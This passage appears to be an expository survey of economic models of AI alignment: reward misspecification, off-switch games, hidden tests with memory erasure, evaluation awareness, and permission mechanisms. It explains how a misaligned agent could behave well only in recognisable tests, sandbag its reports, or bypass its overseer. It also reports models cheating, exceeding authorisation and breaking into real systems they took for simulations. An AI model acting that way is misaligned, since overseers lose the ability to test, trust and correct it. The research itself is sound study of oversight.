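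Neth suggests a less demanding rule: the principal should stop the machine when things are getting worse overall, even if she can't say by how much. To follow this rule, she must know whether her utility is rising or falling and be able to trace the change to the machine, and the machine must let her switch it off. The rule works less well when the harm is slow to appear. If the effects on users take so long to show that revenue has gone from 3.32 to 4.25 before she notices, she has already lost 2.39.

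If she sees only revenue, the whole decline in well-being looks like success. In principle she could work out well-being from revenue, because she knows the constraint and the machine wastes nothing. But revenue differs by only 0.00007 between a well-being of −10 and one of −100, so any realistic error in measuring revenue would hide the difference.

### When the loss is smaller

The theorem describes what happens in the limit. A machine that stopped at any revenue between 2 and 4 would leave the owner better off than at the start. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about what the designer wants, however small, there is a reward containing only that much information that improves on the status quo if the designer limits how hard the machine optimises it. They limit optimisation with a penalty for departing from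 default behaviour, which also gives the machine something to weigh against its reward. The result shows that a good stopping point exists but doesn't identify it.

Marklund and colleagues also argue that making a fixed reward safe for a very capable machine would take a prohibitive amount of information. In their simplest case, suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe and that any given outcome is attainable with probability one in a million. A designer who wants a safe result at least half the time must then convey at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is a small file. The requirement becomes enormous only if safe outcomes are far rarer or particular outcomes are far harder to attain. They assume this is true in complex settings but do not prove it.

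The result also depends on the floor. If the platform had started with 2 of each attribute and well-being couldn't fall below 0, the machine would have raised the owner's utility from 4 to 4.25. Neth points out that the theorem also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although an incomplete reward can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a different condition: some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Complete optimisation then leaves the principal worse off than when she started. This conclusion is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but the harm is still serious and the condition applies more widely.

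The harm also requires a trade-off that eventually leaves the principal worse off. Neth gives an example in which the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, utility is *x* + 2*y* and the reward is *y* alone. Giving up one unit of *x* for one unit of *y* increases her utility, so the machine can maximize *y* without harming her. Some errors in a reward are also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere, which still ranks every output correctly.

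Losses are also smaller when the machine controls only its own effort, because it can neglect what the reward omits but, unlike the machine on the platform, can't use up what the principal already has. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which the reward covers, and that gives some weight to the principal's own objective. Suppose there are two equally valuable kinds, the reward covers one, and the agent weights the reward and the principal's objective equally. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the rewarded kind, and the principal loses about 5 percent of the value that an even split would give.

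A reward that lists every attribute can still fail if it weighs them incorrectly. If the owner rewards 4*x* + *y*, the platform ends at revenue of 4 and well-being of 2, no better for her than the start. With 9*x* + *y*, her utility ends at 5.17. Including well-being at all still limits the damage, because pushing it down to −10 would take a weight on revenue about 20,000 times the weight on well-being. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that when the possible states are bounded, some reward that increases with every attribute will lead to the worst state on the efficient frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant's AI is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction, and gives up satisfaction entirely.

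A designer can also misspecify an objective by treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward but forces the agent through a long period without reward afterwards. If the designer also gives a twentieth of that reward for a useful intermediate step, the agent earns more on average by staying at that step forever.

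### A readable reward and a readable goal

Being able to read the reward is still useful. Wang and Huang compare the reward's weights with the principal's to predict which kinds of quality an agent will neglect. To do this, the principal must know her own weights and what the reward leaves out. The platform's owner learns nothing about well-being from reading a reward for revenue unless she already has well-being in mind.

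So far the machine has pursued exactly the reward she wrote. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that training is never perfect, so a trained model may pursue a different goal. The difference can help or harm her. If she trains a model on revenue alone but it also learns from human writing to give some weight to users, its goal might be 4*x* + *y*, and she would end no worse off than she began. Even if she writes the correct reward, *x* + *y*, training may produce a model that pursues 9*x* + *y*, in which case she ends at 5.17.

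An owner usually can't read a model's goal directly, so she has to test whether its judgments agree with hers. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent can agree with its owner about the other three settings and still rank the collision highest. With twenty switches, it could agree with her on all but one of about a million settings and still choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that such goals are possible but don't estimate how often training produces them. A learned reward has the same weakness. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case in which a reward seems to predict acceptable answers during training, but optimising it makes them less common.

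If the owner could read the goal itself, she would see the problem with the railway agent before it moved a switch, because she already knows that collisions are bad. But if she had never thought about users' well-being, she would see no problem with a platform model that pursues revenue alone, because its goal would match the one she meant to give it.

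## Shutdown when human and machine see different things

The machines in the last section did harm because they pursued something other than what the principal valued. Suppose that problem is solved and the machine has exactly the same goals as the principal. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, says the key difference between such a machine and an employee is that the machine has no interests of its own. Hidden information can still cause trouble, as it did in LaCroix's guessing game. It can affect, for example, whether the machine lets a person switch it off.

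*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that is considering a single action. The machine can act at once, bypassing the principal, switch itself off, or defer to her by proposing the action and waiting while she allows it or switches the machine off. Both parties get the same payoff, which is the action's value to her if it goes ahead and zero if it doesn't. Only she knows that value.

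Suppose the action is worth +3 or −2 to the human with equal probability, and she knows which. Acting at once yields 0.5 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the machine defers, she allows the action when it is worth +3 and stops it when it is worth −2, so deferring yields 1.5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational principal who knows the action's value is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if the machine is 99 percent sure the action is worth +3, deferring yields 2.97 on average and acting yields 2.95.

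The result depends on her choice being evidence about the action's value. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever value the action has. Deferring then yields 1.5 − 2.5*e*, so the machine defers only while *e* is below 0.4. A more confident machine tolerates less error. If it is 90 percent sure of the +3, it stops deferring once *e* passes about 0.07, and if it is certain, it stops deferring at any chance of error. Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

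The original analysis of the off-switch game assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption and found that five statistics determine the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not defer to a person if it doesn't value learning, or if it doubts that it will learn that person's actual preferences.

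### When each side knows something

In the original game, the machine knows nothing relevant that the principal doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side hold private information. In their main example, a user wants a machine to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has a piece of code that works properly on only one version, and only the machine knows whether this is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unused is worth 0, and running it is worth:

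| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks before running the code. On version 1.0 she expects to lose 1, so she stops it. On version 2.0 she expects to gain 2, so she allows it. The average payoff is 1. She turns down legacy code that would have worked on version 1.0, because she can't tell it from the modern code that would crash her computer.

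The machine does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user's answers stay the same, but the pair now collect the payoff of 3 that she was turning down, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues find that no other pair of policies does as well. The machine therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and the two have the same payoffs.

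They also prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make all the decisions at no cost to the payoff. Applied to the file example, this gives:

| What each side sees | Machine's policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| User sees version, machine sees code | Always ask | 1 |
| User sees version, machine sees code | Ask only about modern code | 1.75 |
| User sees both, machine sees code | Always ask | 2 |
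| User sees version, machine sees both | Never ask | 2 |

Showing the human the code raises the payoff to 2, and so does showing the machine the version. But she makes every decision in the first case and none in the second, so a high payoff is no evidence that she is in control.

### Better informed and asked less often

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human or the machine more information never lowers the best average payoff the two can achieve, because they could always ignore the new information. For the same reason, letting them exchange more messages never lowers that payoff.

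There is no such guarantee for deference. In a variant of the file example with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine always asks a user who sees only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full version number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the machine runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. Giving the machine less information doesn't reliably fix this, since Garber and colleagues have another example in which a less informed machine asks less often.

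A limited number of messages can have the same effect. The example below adapts one of theirs but raises one payoff from 1 to 1.5 to break a tie between always asking and asking less. The machine receives one of three signals, the principal sees one of four situations, and the twelve combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of acting.

| Principal sees | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
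|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Situation B | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Situation C | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Situation D | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the machine can send no message beyond the request, its best policy is to ask every time. The human allows the action only in situation D, and the payoff averages 2.5.

Suppose the machine can now attach one of two messages to its request. The messages are best used to distinguish signal 1 from signal 2, because confusing those two leads to large losses. She can then allow the action in A after signal 1 and in B after signal 2. But the machine has no message left for signal 3. If it sends the message for signal 1, she will allow the action in A, where it loses 1, and stop it in C, where it would gain 1.5. Acting at once loses 1 in both A and B but gains 1.5 in C, which is slightly better overall. The messages therefore improve her answers for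 signals 1 and 2 but make them worse for signal 3.

The average payoff rises to 3.29, and the machine asks two times in three instead of every time. With a third message, the machine would ask every time again, and the payoff would be 3.46. Garber and colleagues show that a single extra message can take a machine from always asking to almost never asking when the signal without its own message is by far the most common.

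### A principal who ignores the request

The guarantee about payoffs requires the principal to take the machine's policy into account. Garber and colleagues also consider a principal who ignores that policy and judges an action only by its average value given what she sees. More information can make her worse off. In one example, the payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she learns to recognise a situation in which the action is bad on average. She starts stopping the action there, although the machine was already switching itself off in the bad cases and asking her only in the good ones.

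A machine acting in such a principal's best interests has a reason to keep her less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what a person observes, even when that person plays optimally.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a cost of asking. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a bad shelf at 0.3, so she expects to gain 49 and would approve if asked. Since asking costs 100 and wouldn't change her answer, the robot goes ahead without asking, and the load falls.

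The accident happens because she treats a request as a formality. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she will stop it as soon as it asks. The robot doesn't know whether she minds such accidents, but asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 0.12. A machine that asks permission for everything can't warn her this way, so Tong suggests keeping requests scarce enough that each one is informative.

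### A higher payoff or more deference

It isn't obvious why a principal should object to a machine that bypasses her only when doing so raises her payoff. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what she cares about, as the rewards in the last section did. Deference then protects her against this error, though in the file example, having the machine always ask lowers her modeled payoff by 0.75. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that the payoff is wrong in a way that makes bypassing her 15 worse on average than asking. Bypassing then has an expected loss of 0.75 and an expected gain of 0.71, so she should want the machine to ask every time. The off-switch game can't be used to estimate the chance of such an error, because it assumes that the payoff is right.

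In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes building the insurance into the machine's goals. The machine gets separate scores for deference, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, with weights that put deference ahead of the task. Nayebi proves that this secures deference in the one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game. In the file example, this machine would always ask and accept 1 instead of 1.75. The proof assumes that the machine has these scores as its goals, and training may not produce such a machine.

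### When watching the agent lowers the payoff

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) describes a case where more information makes a fully rational principal worse off. The agent is an expert who cares only about looking able, and the principal can't tie the expert's pay to results. Suppose the expert has to bet on whether a market will rise or fall, which are equally likely. Half of all experts are able, but experts don't know whether they are. An able expert's private signal is always right before a rise but only half the time before a fall. Other experts' signals are right half the time in both cases. An expert who follows the signal wins the bet with probability 5/8.

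If the principal sees only whether the bet succeeded, following the signal is also the expert's best way to look able. A success raises her estimate of the chance that the expert is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3.

If the principal also sees which way the expert bet, she can work out what the market did. Suppose she expects experts to follow their signals. When the market falls, she learns nothing about ability from either bet. When it rises, an expert who bet on a rise is able with probability 2/3, while one who bet on a fall is certainly not able. Betting on a rise never looks worse and sometimes looks better, so an expert whose signal points to a fall will bet on a rise anyway. Prat shows that the bet doesn't depend on the signal in any equilibrium. The expert wins half the time, and the principal learns nothing about ability.

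Holmström's result that extra information can't hurt the principal doesn't apply here, because it assumes that she can write what she observes into a contract. Prat finds that she should hide the action from herself only when one signal is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able experts also detected at least three-quarters of falls, watching the bets would do no harm and would tell her more about who is able. When hiding is worthwhile, she must commit to it beforehand, since she would always gain from looking once the bet has been made.

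In practice, the benefits of transparency may outweigh the harm. Hansen, McMahon and Prat studied the committee that sets American interest rates, whose deliberations became more transparent in 1993. They found evidence of both more discipline and more conformity, and discipline seemed to have the larger effect.

Prat's expert ignores useful information to impress the principal, which lowers her payoff. The machine in the off-switch game shares the human's payoff and uses all its information to raise it. The best payoff therefore can't fall when the human learns more, but she may make fewer of the decisions. Prat's principal can stop the expert from conforming by promising not to look at the bets. A similar promise wouldn't help the human in the off-switch game, because the machine bypasses her when she lacks information that it has. A model trained to impress the people who rate its work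 is closer to Prat's expert than to Garber and colleagues' machine.

### If she could read the machine's information

If the principal could read everything the machine knows, the machine in the file example could ask every time, and the payoff would be 2. A shortage of messages would no longer matter. Tong's operator would see the bad bracket, so she would stop the robot even if she ignored what its request implied. Prat's expert would have nothing to gain by betting against the signal, because once the principal had seen the signal, she would learn nothing more about the expert's ability from the bet.

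In Garber and colleagues' game, a full report from the machine is as useful to the human as reading its information directly, because the machine shares her payoff and has no reason to lie. A report from Prat's expert would not help, because an expert who expected a fall would report a rise for the same reason as before.

Tong's cost of asking would still matter, and so would the principal's mistakes. Suppose she sees both the version and the code but gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Asking about legacy code yields 1.5 − 2*e*, while running it at once yields 1, so the machine bypasses her when *e* is above 0.25. Modern code is worth nothing on average if run without asking, so the machine keeps asking until *e* reaches 0.5.

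## Tests the machine cannot tell from real work

An agent whose goals differ from the principal's can use what it knows against her, unlike the machine in Garber and colleagues' game. It can fake good conduct even if it can't fake an ability. If it can tell a test from real work, it will behave well in the test and do as it likes afterwards, so passing the test is no evidence about its goals. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what a principal gains by keeping the agent from telling the two apart.

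The principal has few ways to control the agent. She can't limit what it does once she deploys it, and she can't fine it, as a tax office can fine people caught in random audits. But she can simulate the task, see whether the agent does well in the simulation, and erase its memory between rounds. For software, erasing memory means starting a fresh copy from the same saved state.

### The game

The agent's task is a choice between a good action and a bad one. The principal gains *G* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one, and an aligned agent has the same payoffs. A misaligned agent loses 1 from the good action and gains *R* from the bad one. If the principal doesn't deploy the agent, everyone gets 0. The game runs as follows:

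1. The principal commits to a number of tests and to a rule that gives her chance of deploying the agent after each possible test record.
2. The agent learns whether it is aligned or misaligned, which the principal never sees.
3. The agent takes the tests, choosing the good or the bad action in each.
4. The principal applies her rule.
5. If she deploys the agent, it chooses once more, this time for real.

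The agent knows the rule but not which round it is in, which economists call imperfect recall. It therefore can't limit its bad behaviour to real work, and must take the bad action with the same probability in every round.

Chen and colleagues chose a hard case, in which a misaligned agent would rather not work at all than work well. If it preferred good work to no work, the principal could almost always get it to behave well, even if it remembered every test.

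### One test and nine tests

In a simplified version, a misaligned agent loses nothing by behaving well, so it cares only about its chance of misbehaving in real work. It misbehaves with probability *x* in each round, and the principal deploys it only if it passes all *n* tests. It passes them all with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ, so its chance of being deployed and then misbehaving is *x*(1 − *x*)ⁿ.

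An agent that always misbehaves fails the first test, but it gains nothing from passing if it never misbehaves. With *n* tests, it maximises its chance of real misconduct by misbehaving each time with probability *x* = 1/(*n* + 1). That chance is 0.25 with one test and about 0.039 with nine. If the agent can recognise deployment, it passes every test and then misbehaves, so the chance is 1 however many tests the principal runs.

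The problem has the same form as the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver has to take the second exit off a motorway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads somewhere dangerous, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he turns off with probability *x* at each exit, he gets home with probability *x*(1 − *x*). This is also the agent's chance of real misconduct when there is one test.

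The puzzle is that the driver may want to change his plan on the way, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn. Suppose he can only plan to take every exit or none. Before leaving he chooses none, which is worth 1 instead of 0. When he reaches an exit, though, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off now looks better, with an expected value of 2. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent sticks to the policy that was best at the start. They think this is reasonable for an agent capable enough to deceive its testers.

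### Screening and discipline

Tests can help the principal in two ways. The first is screening, where a misaligned agent misbehaves during a test and the principal doesn't deploy it. The second is discipline, where the agent behaves well even during real work because the round might be a test. The table shows how the balance between screening and discipline changes when good behavior lowers a misaligned agent's payoff. In that case, the agent loses 1 from the good action and gains 4 from the bad one, and the principal still requires a perfect record.

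| Number of tests | Chance of deployment, good conduct free | Chance of real misconduct, good conduct free | Chance of deployment, good conduct costly | Chance of real misconduct, good conduct costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.082 | 0.17 | 0.060 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| 99 | 0.37 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

When the misaligned agent loses nothing by behaving well, adding tests hardly reduces its chance of deployment but makes it misbehave less often. With nine tests, it misbehaves in only one round in ten. When it loses something by behaving well, it still misbehaves in 28 percent of rounds with nine tests, so it nearly always misbehaves in at least one test.

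Chen and colleagues' first theorem gives the best the principal can do as the number of tests grows. If a misaligned agent behaves well with probability *p*, its average payoff from deployment is *R* − (*R* + 1)*p*, so it will never choose a *p* above *R*/(*R* + 1). The principal gains from deploying a misaligned agent only if *p* is above 1/(*G* + 1). Whether she should screen or discipline depends on which of these two thresholds is larger.

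Suppose *G* is 1 and half of all agents are misaligned. Deploying an untested agent is then worth 0 to the principal on average, because a misaligned one would always misbehave. If she could see each agent's goals and reject the misaligned ones, she would average 0.5.

If *R* is also 1, a misaligned agent behaves well at most half the time, so the principal can't profit from deploying it and should require the agent to pass every test. Adding tests makes the agent more careful, because each round is more likely to be a test, but it also gives the agent more chances to fail. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger. With nine tests, the agent behaves well 45 percent of the time and passes them all less than once in a thousand attempts. As tests are added, the principal's payoff approaches 0.5.

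If *R* is 4, a misaligned agent is willing to behave well up to 80 percent of the time, so the principal should not require a perfect record. She should run a large number of tests, set the passing score slightly below 80 percent, and deploy any agent that reaches it. A misaligned agent that aims below this score will almost certainly not be deployed, and one that aims far above it gives up misconduct without any benefit, so it aims just above the score. She then deploys both types and gets close to 0.8 on average. In this case, hiding the tests is worth more to her than seeing the agent's goals would be if she used that knowledge only to reject misaligned agents.

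### If she can't bind herself

The 80 percent rule works only if the principal can commit to it. If a misaligned agent behaved well enough to be worth deploying, she would want to deploy it whatever its record, and an agent that foresaw this would stop behaving well. So without commitment, she can't gain anything from misaligned agents, and Chen and colleagues prove that her payoff can't exceed the 0.5 she would get from seeing the agent's goals.

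In this example, she can still reach 0.5 with only two tests. She always deploys an agent that behaves well in both, deploys one time in five if it behaves well in the first and badly in the second, and otherwise refuses. A misaligned agent's best reply is to behave well exactly half the time, so deploying it is worth 0 to her on average and she has no reason to change the rule.

A principal who can't erase the agent's memory could instead keep the number of tests random. Suppose *R* is 1 and she draws the number of tests from 0 to 9, each equally likely. A misaligned agent gains nothing by waiting, so it misbehaves in the first round, which is a test nine times in ten. But one time in ten she has to deploy an agent she has never tested, and the scheme fails if she can't commit to doing so. An agent that remembers its tests knows when it has reached the last possible round, which must be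 real, and misbehaves there. She won't deploy it in that round unless she would have deployed it untested, which makes the round before it the last one, and so on. Chen and colleagues prove that tests are then worthless to her, so without commitment she has to erase the agent's memory for testing to be useful.

The scheme suits only some tasks. The principal must be able to simulate the task convincingly and check the result, and the simulation must have no real effects. Finding a proof of a mathematical conjecture meets these conditions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks, which involve long plans, are often the hardest to simulate and to check. They also note that the prospect of failing a test may not deter a misaligned agent much if it expects the principal to deploy a successor with similar goals.

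### How much the agent may notice

Screening can work even when the agent sees clues about whether a round is a test. Chen and colleagues prove that it still becomes perfect as the number of tests grows, provided that every clue the agent might see in real work also appears in tests at some minimum rate.

However, the number of tests can become very large. Suppose *R* is 4, the principal demands a perfect record, and the agent gets an independent clue in each round that correctly identifies 80 percent of real tasks. The table shows the chance, calculated with Chen and colleagues' formula, that a misaligned agent passes the tests and then misbehaves.

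| Share of tests the agent recognises | 12 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clues at all | 0.007 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 80 percent | 0.10 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 90 percent | 0.23 | 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| 99 percent | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.008 |

A clue that appears only in real work is more dangerous, because the agent can behave well until it sees one. With *R* at 4, the agent gains 4 in deployments where the clue appears and loses 1 in those where it doesn't. The strategy therefore benefits the agent if the clue appears in more than a fifth of deployments, and in that case no number of tests will screen out the agent.

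### Whether models recognise tests

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) sets the same two conditions for an effective evaluation: the agent must be unable to tell simulation from reality, and it must forget whether it has been through a simulation before. Developers can meet the second condition by starting a fresh copy of the agent, but the first is harder to meet.

In 2025, Joe Needham and co-authors published the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. They used a standard score called AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents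 carrying out tasks.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on 12 models with 746 transcripts, using the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. If the models answered honestly, these scores should be an upper limit on what they would notice unprompted, because the study asked them outright.

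If a model's ratings of tests and of real work follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.89 means it can classify about 81 percent of each correctly, and 0.95 means about 88 percent. The principal would need to run more tests on a model this accurate, but testing would still work as long as the model's mistakes are independent from one test to the next.

Models will often be able to tell tests from real work. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were many variants of three scenarios, and the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three. When a model recognises a scenario as a test, running a thousand variants of it provides little more evidence than running one.

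Testers can try to build tests out of real work. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. This also prevents anything the model writes from affecting the original user. But the rest of the conversation still carries the style of whichever model wrote it. Li and colleagues found that every model they tried rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Replacing up to nine of the latest messages didn't remove the difference.

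In the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Models can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs of suspicion in their internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports such signs in about 29 percent of test transcripts. A later measure counts only transcripts in which the suspicion appears to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives that share as 32 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 43 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2.

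The percentages in the table above come from tests alone, so they don't show what share of tests a model recognises. A model that was just as suspicious during real work couldn't tell tests from real work. cheema also complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of whether suspicion makes the model behave better or worse.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut cheating from 34 percent of runs to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer whose tests are easy to recognise would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when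 it doesn't think it is being tested.

### When the machine takes reality for a test

Fable 5.2 behaved better when told that someone was measuring its behaviour, but other models have behaved worse when told that their surroundings were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a fictional target and said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

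Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators later showed each piece of evidence from the run, without its context, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 percent of its steps. When the investigators replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that possibility more often but carried on at much the same rate. It dropped its plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

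So uncertainty about whether a situation is real doesn't restrain an agent by itself. It restrains the agent in Chen and colleagues' model because an agent that misbehaves in a test loses its chance of deployment. In these exercises, breaking in was the task, and the instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. A model that thought the whole internet was part of the exercise had little reason to expect that attacking the wrong target would count against it. This is like a principal in the simplified game who deploys the agent whatever it does in the tests. The agent then misbehaves in every round, whether or not it can tell tests from real work.

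An agent doesn't need bad goals to fail in this way. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to finishing the exercise, -50 to harming a real company, and 0 to harming a simulated one. It will go ahead whenever it puts the chance that the company is real below 2 percent. At one point the investigators asked Mythos 5 to estimate that chance, and it answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent at most. Chen and colleagues' aligned agent can't make this mistake, because in their model it prefers the good action and gains nothing from the bad one, even in a test.

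Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. It was unsure whether it had permission, and a more realistic simulation wouldn't have resolved that.

One remedy is to make conduct in tests count. Anthropic's principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, call it prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". Developers have also begun to test for restraint directly. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond what they are authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside the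 evidence that the model recognises tests.

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after saying they were in a simulation. This time they were right, so the experiment can't show whether they would have held back from a real target.

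## Permissions for a machine of unknown ability and bias

In Chen and colleagues' model, the principal could deploy an agent or refuse to, but she couldn't limit what it did afterwards. The owner of an AI agent usually can, for example by giving it a small budget, letting it read a database without changing it, or making it ask before it sends an email. The right amount of freedom depends on the machine's ability and on any bias in its goals, and the owner may know neither. Bergemann and colleagues set up a general model of this choice and then solve two simple cases, one where machines differ in both ability and bias and one where they differ only in bias.

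### Reports, instructions and rewards

An agent's type in this framework consists of its goals, the actions it is able to carry out, and what it believes and can find out about the state of the world. Only the agent knows its type. The principal commits to a mechanism, which runs as follows:

1. The agent makes a report about its type.
2. The mechanism tells the agent what to do in each situation it may meet, and attaches a reward to every action. An infinitely bad reward amounts to a ban.
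3. The agent privately learns something about the state.
4. The agent chooses among the actions it is able to carry out and collects the reward.

A report can be a statement, a test score, a proposed action awaiting approval, a record of conduct on probation, or anything else the principal observes before she sets the rewards and permissions. Sandbagging is therefore a false report. An agent can understate its abilities but not overstate them, because it cannot fake an ability it lacks. It can, however, claim any goals.

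A model doesn't need to be cunning to give a false report, either. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or discard the models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models will tend to be ones that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

The principal could combine tests, messages and rewards in endless ways. The revelation principle lets her consider only one kind of mechanism, in which the agent reports its type, receives instructions, and has no reason to lie or disobey. A mechanism of this kind can achieve any outcome that a more complicated one can, because an intermediary can ask the agent for its type, play the complicated mechanism as that type would have played it, and pass on the resulting instructions. If an agent could gain by lying to the intermediary, it could also have gained by imitating the other type in the original mechanism, but each type was already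 playing that mechanism as well as it could.

This argument assumes that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can pass for the third.

A mechanism has to deter lying and disobedience in combination, because the agent acts after it reports. For example, a model might deliberately fail a hacking test so that its owner gives it internet access, and then use the access to hack. A mechanism that deterred lying only by agents that would obey afterwards would not prevent this.

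### What free rewards can't buy

Even when rewards are free, how far the principal can overcome the agent's preferences depends on what she can measure. The table summarizes Bergemann and colleagues' classification.

| | State not measured | State measured coarsely | State measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action not measured** | Rewards achieve nothing | Rewards can draw out what the agent believes about the measured signal | Rewards can draw out what the agent believes about the state, but not its goals or abilities |
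| **Action measured coarsely** | Rewards separate only the actions that the measure separates | Rewards depend on two rough measures | Rewards for broad kinds of action can vary with the state |
| **Action measured exactly** | Each action has one reward, whatever the state | Each action's reward can vary with a rough measure of the state | First best |

Suppose the state is 0 or 1, and the principal wants the action to match it. A hostile machine loses 1 whenever the action matches the state. The principal sees the action but not the state. To get action 0 in state 0, she must make the reward for action 0 at least 1 higher than the reward for action 1. To get action 1 in state 1, she must make the reward for action 1 at least 1 higher than the reward for action 0. No rewards, however large, satisfy both conditions.

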